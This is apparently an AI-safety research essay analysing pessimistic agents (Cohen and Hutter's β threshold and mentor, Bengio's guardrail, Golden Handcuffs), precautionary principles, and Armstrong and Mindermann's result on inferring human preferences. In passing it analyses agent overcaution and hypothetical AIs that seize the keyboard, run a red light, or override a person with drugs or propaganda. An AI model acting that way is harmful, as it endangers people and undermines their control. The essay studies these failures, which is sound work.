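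According to the post, designers only need an upper limit on the computation needed to recognise the bad outcome. That limit is enough to put the right strange model on the list, but to choose β, designers also need to know how small c_E might be. No single β below 1 gives a guarantee for every event, because the weights of infinitely many strange models add up to at most 1, so some fall below any threshold.

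A designer could give extra weight to strange models about harmful events. But this requires a description of what counts as harmful, and Cohen and Hutter designed the agent for cases where nobody can write one.

### How far the mentor helps

Cohen and Hutter address overcaution with the mentor. If the mentor stacks the boxes in a pyramid and the reward stays above zero, the strange model for pyramids has made a false prediction with complete certainty, so its weight drops to zero. Nobody needs to demonstrate the coolant leak, so its strange model is not ruled out. The mentor thus separates harmless novelties from harmful ones, which β could not do.

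This assumes that the mentor is available whenever the agent asks, knows which novelties are harmless, and never causes E, even when taking over partway through something the agent started. The proof also guarantees only as much reward as the mentor would get. If a useful action has never occurred to the mentor, the proof doesn't ensure that the agent will ever take it.

If the agent only matched the mentor, a program that imitates the mentor would do nearly as well. Cohen and Hutter give an informal reason to expect the agent to outperform the mentor. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use any pattern in its observations that is at least 99% likely to be real, and people probably miss many such patterns. This is plausible, but the safety argument needs a higher β. In the example above, β = 0.99 is far too low to guarantee anything about an event with c_E = 0.001.

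Cohen wrote in his post that he did not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust, and that it might never become much better than a human. He expected that a much lower β would be enough to stop the agent from seizing the keyboard, because the model that forbids this could have a lot of weight.

More broadly, Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post for the Alignment Newsletter, questioned whether any method that ignores what people value can be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and still useful enough to replace other AI systems. Shah also took Cohen to mean that at a safe β the agent might always defer to the mentor. Under the paper's assumptions the agent can't always defer, since the probability of deferring falls to zero for every β below 1. But the proof doesn't limit how long this takes, so the agent could still defer for any length of time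 that matters in practice.

### Other ways to set the threshold

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of theories to check another system's actions. Its guardrail blocks an action if any theory in the set gives it too high a probability of causing harm. A theory stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Setting α = 0.05 keeps three theories when the weights are the five from the start of this section. The same threshold drops all of the thousand strange models, including any that would have prevented a disaster.

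The experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated row of ten slot machines. Each machine had up to ten features, and a hidden list, one of 1,024 possible, determined which features paid out. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode, which ended the game. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were small. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

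The guarantee in this paper also requires a very small α. For the true theory to stay in the set with 99% probability, α must be below 0.01 times that theory's starting weight. With 1,024 equally likely lists, this is about 0.00001, and the guardrail then starts with every theory in the set. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The remedy they suggest is again a mentor.

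Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, apply pessimism to imitation in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They aim to train an AI for reward while penalising it for departing from a model of a trusted person's behaviour. An ordinary Bayesian model rules out only what the person is known never to do, so they use a pessimistic model that rules out anything the person might never do. With high probability, this model gives no action a higher probability than the person would. They concede that a continuing need for human help may be a significant drawback.

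The most direct successor to the 2020 agent drops maximin. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, criticise the earlier design as complicated and note that its safety bound depends on the complexity of the true world. Their agent maximises expected value. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, for some large L. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

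This brings back the other kind of fanaticism, in which a huge stake makes up for a tiny weight. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, whatever it does. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so it must hand over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 1,999, that happens at p = 0.001. The designer no longer chooses which models to keep, but still decides, by choosing L, how unlikely a danger must be for the agent to ignore it.

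If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent is guaranteed never to cause E before a mentor does. Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. The required L no longer depends on the complexity of the true world, because every model that fits the evidence has its own strange copy, and the copies together keep a fixed share of the total weight. But each extra bit in K(E) doubles both the required L and the upper limit on the average number of steps on which the agent may have to hand over for safety. With L = 1,000, a starting weight of 1 in 2^100 for the true world, and a discount factor of 0.99 (each reward counts 1% less than the one before), that limit is about 6.9 million steps.

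A single demonstration by the mentor is also not enough to make an action acceptable, because "E happens for the second time" is itself an event, with a description only slightly longer than E's. Under Ebtekar and Cohen's bound, if L is a thousand times larger than the minimum for E, mentors must cause E at least 36 times before the agent can cause it. Reaching the millionth step is also a new event with a short description, so with a large enough L the agent hands control to the mentor at that step even if nothing unusual is happening.

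Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If E is beyond the mentors' abilities, the agent may not achieve it either. They suggest that more capable or more adventurous mentors might help, if someone can first verify that those mentors are safe. That person has to decide which untried actions are acceptable without relying on the agent's weights.

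## Reliability tests and the precautionary principle: deciding which possibilities count

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses the threshold β to cut its list of models by weight, then applies maximin to the models that remain. Decades earlier, the philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) proposed a similar procedure for human decisions in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*. Their test for what to keep is how reliable a probability is, meaning how good the information behind it is.

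### Betting on three tennis matches

In their example, Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in match A, including their past results and current form, and concludes that they are evenly matched. She has never heard of the players in match B. She has heard that one player in match C is far better than the other, but not which one.

If pressed, Miss Julie would give every player a 0.5 probability of winning. An expected-value rule that uses only this number treats the three matches alike. Yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on match A.

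Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore describe her beliefs with the set of all probability distributions compatible with what she knows. Each distribution has a degree of reliability, ρ. She chooses a minimum level, ρ₀, and discards the distributions that fall below it. She then applies maximin to the options' expected utilities under the remaining distributions.

Suppose a bet on one player wins 12 units or loses 10. If the player's probability of winning is 0.5, the bet has an expected value of 1 unit. Not betting is worth 0.

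| Match | Probabilities of winning that she keeps | Lowest expected value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.56 | bet |
| B | 0 to 1 | −10 | don't bet |
| C | 0 and 1 | −10 | don't bet |

With excellent information, only one distribution passes the reliability test, and the rule is the same as maximising expected utility. The rule becomes ordinary maximin when there is no information, because all distributions are then equally reliable.

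The level ρ₀ depends on how much risk Miss Julie will accept. If she lowers ρ₀ until match A's range includes 0.45, the bet's lowest expected value drops to −0.1 and she stops betting, even though she has learned nothing new about the players.

A reliability test for readings of a goal would measure how well the designer's instructions and explanations support each reading. The carbon-14 question then resembles match B, because nothing the diamond agent's makers wrote favours either answer. Any threshold therefore keeps both readings or drops both, and a cautious designer would want to keep both. But the test could also favour a bizarre reading. The reading that counts only carbon atoms with no parts fits the makers' definition perfectly, because they took atoms to be basic objects. Someone could mark it down only by knowing that the makers wanted real diamonds and were wrong only about physics.

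### Why preferences don't tell an agent what to consider

In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler reached almost the same rule by starting from people's choices. Their paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begins with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. Many people prefer to bet on the known mixture, whichever colour they have to name.

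No single probability explains this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn. The same preference for black implies that black's probability is also below 0.5, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. If the person instead considers every probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either colour in the unknown urn has a lowest expected value of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

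Gilboa and Schmeidler list conditions on preferences that lead to this rule. Most are standard, such as transitivity, but two allow Ellsberg's choices. Certainty-independence requires that a person's ranking of two options stay the same when each is mixed in equal proportion with the same sure result. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to name, for instance, gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains, and the compromise plan in the corridor was attractive for the same reason.

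Anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. The set is unique if it is convex (it contains every average of its members) and the person prefers some options to others.

This lets us work out the set from someone's choices. If dollars are units of utility, a person who values a bet on either colour in the unknown urn at $40 has the range 0.4 to 0.6. Someone who values each bet at $48 has the range 0.48 to 0.52, and someone who values each at $1 has the range 0.01 to 0.99. All three have the same information and satisfy the same conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to call any of them mistaken. Their ranges reflect both what they know about the urn and how much they dislike not knowing more.

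A designer faces the opposite task of supplying a set to give an agent preferences, because an agent that hasn't been built yet has no preferences from which to recover one. The theorem guarantees that the agent will then be consistent, even if the set contains something absurd.

Both theories also assume a single utility function, so outcomes are measured on the same scale under every probability distribution. But different readings of a goal are different utility functions, so a designer who borrows either theory still has to find the common unit and zero that the low-impact agent needed.

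### Catastrophes on both sides

The dispute over which possibilities deserve attention has been sharpest in environmental policy, where it concerns the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites asbestos as a reason for such a principle. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. A well-known version of the principle, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect.

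Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition describes how strong the evidence must be, and a remedy describes what to do. Manson criticized a version he called the catastrophe principle, in which the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition requires only that it be possible.

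His objection follows a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. For all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe just to be safe, so belief could also lead to eternal suffering. In the same way, a precaution could lead to catastrophe. A new crop might destroy an ecosystem, but banning it might lead to famine, and the famine to a nuclear war. The catastrophe principle then forbids both growing the crop and banning it.

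Maximin gives an answer here, but not a sensible one. Suppose the worst possible outcome of growing the crop scores −1,000 and the worst possible outcome of banning it scores −1,001. Maximin recommends growing the crop. An opponent could reverse this by imagining a disaster for the crop that scores −1,002, so if an outcome only has to be possible to count, the decision depends on who can imagine the worse disaster.

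Requiring stronger evidence would exclude such stories, but Turner and Hartzell argue that if the requirement is too strict, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it. They see no obvious place to set the threshold between too lax and too strict.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only in certain circumstances. Building on John Rawls, he gave four conditions:

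1. The decision-maker has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very insecure ones.
2. The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why maximin needs conditions like his by comparing two options. The first gives 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and the second gives 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even though a chance to gain 8 seems well worth the risk of losing 1. The case fails Gardiner's second condition if the decision-maker values the extra 8, and his third if 5 is an acceptable result.

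The corridor agent would fail these conditions too. Using maximin, it gave up most of its score on the sensible reading for only 0.1 on a bizarre one. Anyone who held the sensible reading would care a great deal about that loss and very little about the 0.1. This seems to rule out maximin without anyone having to call the bizarre reading unrealistic.

However, "care little" and "unacceptable" refer to the decision-maker's values, which the agent here is unsure about. Under the bizarre reading, time at the right end is worthless, and a plan that scores zero has failed completely. To apply Gardiner's conditions, the designer has to decide which reading's values count, and this already gives the sensible reading a special position.

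*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. It also denies that anyone can rank such practices from weak to strong. If that is right, a designer can't specify an agent's caution just by choosing a level on a single scale.

### Who decides what is realistic

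A case from Sven Ove Hansson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, shows how much can depend on the realism condition. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists hold three opinions about whether to add iron acetate. It may be the only thing that can save the lake, the lake may recover without it, or the lake may die whatever anyone does. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, at a cost of 5, while the death of the lake would cost 12. (The encyclopedia's table omits a minus sign, which the one below restores.)

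| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, but only because of the most pessimistic opinion, that the lake will die anyway. If the decision-makers dismiss that opinion, the lowest values become −5 for adding the chemical and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin recommends the chemical. Minimising the worst regret recommends the chemical in both cases, with a largest regret of 5 against 7 for doing nothing.

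David Resnik, who defends a different precautionary principle, suggests grounds for taking a threat seriously, such as whether the hypothesis behind it is coherent, is simple, explains things well, and has precedents or close analogies. He adds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. On this view, an agent that uses a probability threshold like β would not be measuring plausibility.

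Probability is awkward to use here. Suppose a climate model gives an ice sheet an 18% chance of starting to collapse by 2050, and scientists think there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. Multiplying the two gives 9%. If their confidence in the model falls to 10%, the product falls to 1.8%, which may be below the threshold. The rule therefore requires less precaution when the evidence is worse, although poor evidence seems like a reason to be more careful.

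A natural answer is that the collapse did become less credible, and that we want more caution because we think something worse might happen instead. That would be a different outcome, with its own evidence. Carter and Peterson, who raised the puzzle, explain in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* why they remain sceptical of Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen's earlier claim to have solved it.

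The Wingspread statement leaves the judgment to an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected. Participants can still consult evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. For example, geologists can study how ice sheets collapsed in the past, and later events may prove their conclusions wrong.

A reading of a goal has no comparable record. The main evidence about what the makers meant comes from the makers, so the people judging a reading are largely the people who supply the evidence for it. This gives them an authority that no scientist has about an ice sheet, and nobody is better placed to reject the left end of the corridor. But their authority is less useful on questions they have never thought about, such as carbon-14.

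### Penalties in place of a cut-off

A cut-off treats a candidate just above the line as fully possible and one just below it as impossible. Economists have developed a gentler rule that considers every probability distribution but adds a penalty for implausible ones. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave its general form in 2006. In terms of readings, the value of an action a is

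V(a) = min over p of [Σ p(R) · V_R(a) + c(p)].

Here p is any way of distributing weight over the readings R, and c(p) is its penalty, which is never negative. The agent imagines an opponent who chooses p to minimize the action's expected value plus c(p). Economists call these preferences variational. Maximin over a pruned set is the special case in which the penalty is zero if all the weight is on the kept readings and infinite otherwise.

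Multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced for economic models that might be wrong, use a particular penalty. It is a number θ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from the agent's own weights q. The minimum then has an exact formula:

V(a) = −θ · log Σ q(R) · exp(−V_R(a)/θ).

This is the soft minimum from the low-impact proposals, with θ in place of t and a weighted average in place of a plain one.

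The penalty for moving all the weight to a reading with weight w is θ · log(1/w). With θ = 1 and a weight of one in a million, that is about 13.8. The low weight therefore offsets only about 13.8 units of loss. Suppose a plan scores zero on every other reading and loses some amount on this one:

| Loss on the unlikely reading | Expected value | Multiplier rule, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.000005 | −0.00015 |
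| 10 | −0.00001 | −0.022 |
| 20 | −0.00002 | −6.2 |
| 100 | −0.0001 | −86.2 |

The reading hardly matters if its loss is below 13.8, but well above that, nearly every further unit of loss counts in full. For large losses, the multiplier rule is much more fanatical than expected value. A loss of 100 lowers the expected value by 1 only if its weight is 0.01, whereas a weight of about 6 in 10⁴⁴ is enough to lower the value under the multiplier rule by the same amount.

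Defenders of the precautionary principle often accept that greater harms require less evidence, but only once a threat has passed a minimum standard of plausibility. The multiplier rule has no such minimum. A larger θ makes the agent more tolerant. At θ = 10, the same loss of 100 lowers the value by only about 0.2, but the implausible reading controls the choice again when the loss is ten times larger.

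Goal translation limits this, because translated values can't leave the range of the original goal. If that range is 0 to 1 and θ = 1, a reading with a weight of one in a million lowers a plan's value by at most about 0.000002, but the multiplier rule is then almost identical to expected value and offers little of the caution that maximin provided. At θ = 0.01, the same reading can lower the value by 0.86. So θ serves as a plausibility threshold, and the designer still has to choose both θ and the weights.

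Another argument for stressing bad outcomes doesn't depend on vague probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk supports the precautionary principle better than aversion to uncertain probabilities does, and describes versions of the principle that put extra emphasis on the worst case without ignoring the others. This approach would suit a designer who can already assign weights to readings, but it doesn't help in assigning them.

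### The argument that pruning brings the choice back

Each of these rules leaves the designer with something to decide about which readings count. One can turn this into a general argument against pruning:

1. A designer adopts maximin because they can't tell which reading of the goal is right.
2. If the candidate set includes every reading, a bizarre one can control the agent's choice, so the designer has to remove some.
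3. To do so, the designer needs a test that separates bizarre readings from sensible ones.
4. A test that ignores what the goal is for can't reliably separate them.
5. A test that takes the purpose into account requires the designer to know the purpose.
6. A designer who knew the purpose could choose the right reading directly.

If all six are true, designers who need maximin can't prune well, and designers who can prune well don't need maximin.

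The corridor case supports the claim that tests are unreliable when they ignore purpose. The test of matching the sensors excluded the bizarre reading, but it also excluded the reasonable suggestion to stand one step short of the end. Cohen and Hutter's weights were no better for distinguishing a toxic leak from a pyramid of boxes.

The argument's last step is the weak one, because people can know part of a purpose without knowing all of it. Someone translating a letter may be unsure whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial firm, and still be certain that it doesn't mean a violin. Rejecting absurd readings takes less knowledge than finding the right one. This is the best reply to the argument, and it seems clearly correct about many single readings. A person who wanted the agent at the right end of the corridor can reject the left end without having a view about where the agent should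 stand in a longer corridor.

But maximin demands a lot from this limited knowledge, because the designer has to exclude every absurd reading. Suppose a program generates a thousand absurd readings and a test catches 99% of them. Ten survive, and any one of them may control the choice. If the agent maximized expected value instead, ten readings with tiny weights and modest stakes would barely affect its choice. The designer can't simply make the test stricter, because it may then reject a sensible reading that would have prevented a disaster.

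Pruning implausible readings can also take more knowledge than it seems to. Narrowing 1,000 equally likely readings to ten takes about 6.6 bits of information, and narrowing those ten to one takes another 3.3, so the pruning requires two thirds of the information needed to identify a single reading. Those 6.6 bits may still be much easier to get, since a person can dismiss a violin at a glance. But for a long list, someone has to turn that judgement into a rule that works on readings nobody has looked at.

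### Four readings and two thresholds

Suppose the diamond-maker has four readings, with weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. The first and most likely reading counts all diamonds, the second excludes those with carbon-14, and the third counts only diamonds large enough to see. The fourth is left unspecified for now. The agent has two plans. It keeps every reading whose weight is at least the threshold.

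| | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.09 | Weight 0.01 | Lowest at threshold 0.02 | Lowest at threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Plan Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.02, the agent drops the last reading and chooses X. At 0.005, it keeps all four and chooses Y. The expected values, about 0.83 for X and 0.40 for Y, are the same at both thresholds. A penalty does not remove the reversal. With the multiplier rule, the agent chooses X at θ = 0.1 and Y at θ = 0.05.

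Part of this result favours the reply, because every threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.6 leads to plan X. The designer has to decide whether to keep the last reading, but not whether carbon-14 counts or how large a diamond must be.

The weights are less helpful because they depend on how finely the readings are divided. If someone split the reading that excludes carbon-14 into twenty, each allowing a slightly different trace of it, each might have a weight of 0.015. A threshold of 0.02 would then drop all twenty, although together they still have 30% of the weight.

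A threshold also doesn't take into account what a reading means. Suppose the last reading counts only carbon without parts, and Y spends most of its resources searching for some. The agent should then drop that reading and choose X. Now suppose instead that the last reading counts only diamonds made without hurting anyone. X takes carbon from wherever it can, including people's bodies, while Y uses mines where accidents still injure some workers. Dropping the reading would now be a disaster, but the weights and values could be exactly the same as before, so any threshold that gives X in the first case would also give X in the second.

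A person who read the two descriptions could tell them apart immediately, without deciding anything about carbon-14. The reply succeeds to that extent, because the designer can prune readings without first finding the right one. But the person can make this judgement because they know something about the makers' purposes, and the threshold contributes nothing to it.

Deciding whether to prune the last reading is harder if it counts only natural diamonds from underground. X scores zero because it makes all its diamonds in a factory, while Y digs up a few. If the diamonds are for drill bits, this reading is absurd, because factory diamonds cut just as well. If they are gems for customers who insist on natural stones, it may be correct. The designer therefore has to decide what the diamonds are for before deciding whether to prune the reading, and maximin was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

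## Inferring a person's goals: why the simplest readings include wrong ones

A designer who can't say what a goal is for could let the agent find out by watching people. The agent would list the readings that fit a person's behaviour and keep only the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails. Some of the simplest readings are absurd, and the exact opposite of the person's goal is about as simple as the goal itself.

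Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Many of its methods assume that people usually choose well and make only random mistakes, much as Rob assumed that Alice was fairly good at writing reward functions. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and an agent that expects only random ones may conclude that they wanted the results.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player, also called Alice, has a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, and he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and is judging by the cards, which make her the clear favourite. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot and is judging by his confidence, which suggests he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both explain her call.

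### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour with a pair, (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which picks an action for every state, so the planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The pair fits when p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows. The agent already knows π for every state, including states the person will never reach, so watching the person for longer can't help.

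By Theorem 1, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Any reward function therefore fits any person's behavior, given a suitable planner.

Acting cautiously can't rule out high regret either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. For any reward function R, a policy's value under −R is minus its value under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst values available under R. At least one of those regrets is therefore at least half that gap.

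### Three degenerate pairs

Results like Theorem 1 usually stop mattering once simpler hypotheses get more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a very low K. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no pattern shortens the program.

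They then describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any person but explain nothing. The reward function R_π gives 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: always returns π | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | The person never makes a mistake |
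| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | The person makes a mistake at every step |

These pairs are so simple because they need only a little more code than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces π, and the extra code turns π into a degenerate pair. For the first one, the code wraps π in a planner that always returns it, and adds a reward of zero. The greedy planner needs only a loop that compares actions.

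Negation is just as simple to describe. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function and then applies p. If (p, R) fits the person, then p(R) is their policy π. Given −R, the planner −p flips the sign back and also returns p(R), so (−p, −R) fits too.

How many bits these steps add depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of them adds more than c bits. In such a language, they prove two results:

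- Each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits (Proposition 7).
- The complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits (Proposition 8).

### Is the intended pair more complicated?

Neither proposition compares the degenerate pairs with the intended pair, which matches human judgement about what the person wants and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is well above the minimum complexity, but their argument is informal.

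One of their arguments is that the intended pair has to include the exact size of every human bias. In a well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

It also has to settle questions that people disagree about. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choices were rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy π describes what people choose, but not which of these judgements is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have searched for thousands of years for a simple account of human rationality without finding one.

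However, the intended pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest one that fits. Every degenerate pair contains π, and any program that produces a whole person's behaviour is long. If the behaviour comes from certain goals and a certain biased way of pursuing them, the shortest program for π might consist of those two parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, which is consistent with Proposition 7.

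The best answer is that the intended pair contains information about mistakes that π lacks. One can use the pair to calculate the person's regret in every state. If no short program can calculate this regret from π, the intended pair must be considerably longer than π. Nobody has found a short program that does this, which is some evidence for the conjecture but far from a proof.

A degenerate pair predicts a person's behaviour perfectly well. It does harm only when an AI takes the reward function out of the pair and pursues it. A similar argument therefore doesn't seem to threaten physics, where one could pair empty laws with a starting condition that lists everything that will ever happen.

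The result about −R doesn't depend on this dispute, because even if the intended pair is the simplest, its negation is at most c bits longer.

### What maximin does with the simple readings

Armstrong and Mindermann don't apply maximin to these pairs, so the calculations in this part are this report's own except where credited to them. Suppose the agent keeps every pair within a certain number of bits of the simplest, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent kept models by weight. If the intended pair is more than c bits above the simplest, any cut-off loose enough to keep it also keeps all three degenerate pairs. The cut-off will probably keep −R as well, because it would exclude −R only if it were less than c bits above the intended pair.

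Consider three policies for the agent:

| Policy | Value under R | Value under −R | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Third | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

A maximin agent picks the second policy because its value is closest to zero. How good a policy is under R makes no difference, so the choice depends entirely on the baseline. As with the routes in Lavaland, an agent that used one of the policies as its baseline would pick that policy. An agent that minimises its worst regret also picks the second policy, whose largest regret is 0.8, compared with 1.5 for the others.

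The degenerate readings can do worse than make the agent timid. Suppose an AI drives in place of a person who always stops at red lights:

| | R | −R | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Drive on | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

An agent that uses maximin drives through the red light. Under −R_π, whatever the person would have done gets the lowest possible score, so an agent that keeps this reading has a strong reason to do something else.

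Many other readings also remain, because the indifferent planner fits every reward function. Describing it together with a new reward function takes roughly the bits needed for π plus those needed for the new function. If the intended pair is 1,000 bits above the minimum, a cut-off that keeps it also keeps nearly every reward function with a description well under 1,000 bits. These include functions that reward or punish the person for always taking the first action on a list.

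Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in a reading's description halves its weight. If negation adds ten bits, −R has about a thousandth of the weight of R. An expected-value agent choosing between those two would follow R almost exactly, while a maximin agent would give −R as much influence as before. But if the intended pair is 100 bits longer than the pair containing R_π, its weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller, and the expected-value agent has almost no reason to follow R.

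Armstrong and Mindermann describe how an unlikely reward function can control an expected-value agent's choice, and compare this to Pascal's wager. An AI can leave a person alone or override their behaviour, for instance with drugs or propaganda, so that they pursue a different reward function. The AI gives a small weight to the possibility that the overridden person really wants what they now pursue.

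Suppose that weight is 0.01, and that the person left alone achieves 0.3 under R, the best possible score. The AI finds a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. Pursuing it scores 1 under the new reward function and 0.295 under R. Overriding the person has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.295, or about 0.302, so the AI does it. Under maximin, the AI would leave the person alone, because 0.295 is less than 0.3. This protection disappears if the person makes mistakes and achieves only 0.2. The AI could then make them pursue R perfectly, which scores 0.3 on either reading, so it would take control under both rules.

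### Changing the language or the measure

The results assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the results are false in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes a very long program. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

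This is a real gap in the theorem, but it doesn't help the designer much, because designing such a language requires already knowing the intended pair. An ordinary language doesn't reliably favour R over −R either, since a program can describe a person as minimising costs about as easily as maximising rewards.

Another option is to count running time as well as length. This seems to penalise the greedy planner. With 1,000 possible actions, it has to check the reward of each, and every check of R_π runs π again. The indifferent planner runs π only once, so its pair stays simple by this measure. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the greedy pairs stay simple too if planners can read a reward function's code. The planner can then detect that the code for R_π is only π in a wrapper, and run π once.

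Limiting the complexity of just one half of the pair fails too, because a zero reward is the simplest reward function and the greedy planner is extremely simple. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a new pair could use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires. Banning the three pairs by name has the same problem, since slightly altered versions remain.

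### Looking inside the person

Two people with the same policy may reason differently, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this difference could reveal what each person wants. They illustrate this with two short programs for Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who reads the programs can tell that the first Alice is the one who wants the money.

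But the reader can tell only because the variables have names such as "card estimate" and "player estimate". Brains have no such labels. Someone would first have to work out which activity in Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. This is called the symbol grounding problem. An agent that had solved it would have much better evidence than behaviour provides, so the objection does limit the theorems, which show only that the goal can't be found from the policy and simplicity alone.

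Watching Alice play other hands might also help, especially hands in which she already knows Bob's cards. If she folds whenever she is sure to lose, most people would conclude that she wants money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion already relies on assumptions about how people pursue goals. Asking her also requires assumptions, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the agent needs some reason to think that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

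### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to give the agent "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply. They connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. The theorems apply to people too, so people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

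The Lavaland method made an assumption of this kind. Its formula multiplies Alice's reliability β by her intended reward w, so flipping the signs of both leaves the probabilities unchanged. A designer who is good at pursuing w and one who is equally bad at pursuing −w are therefore equally likely to write any given function. Requiring β to be positive rules out the second designer, but nothing Alice writes could justify that requirement.

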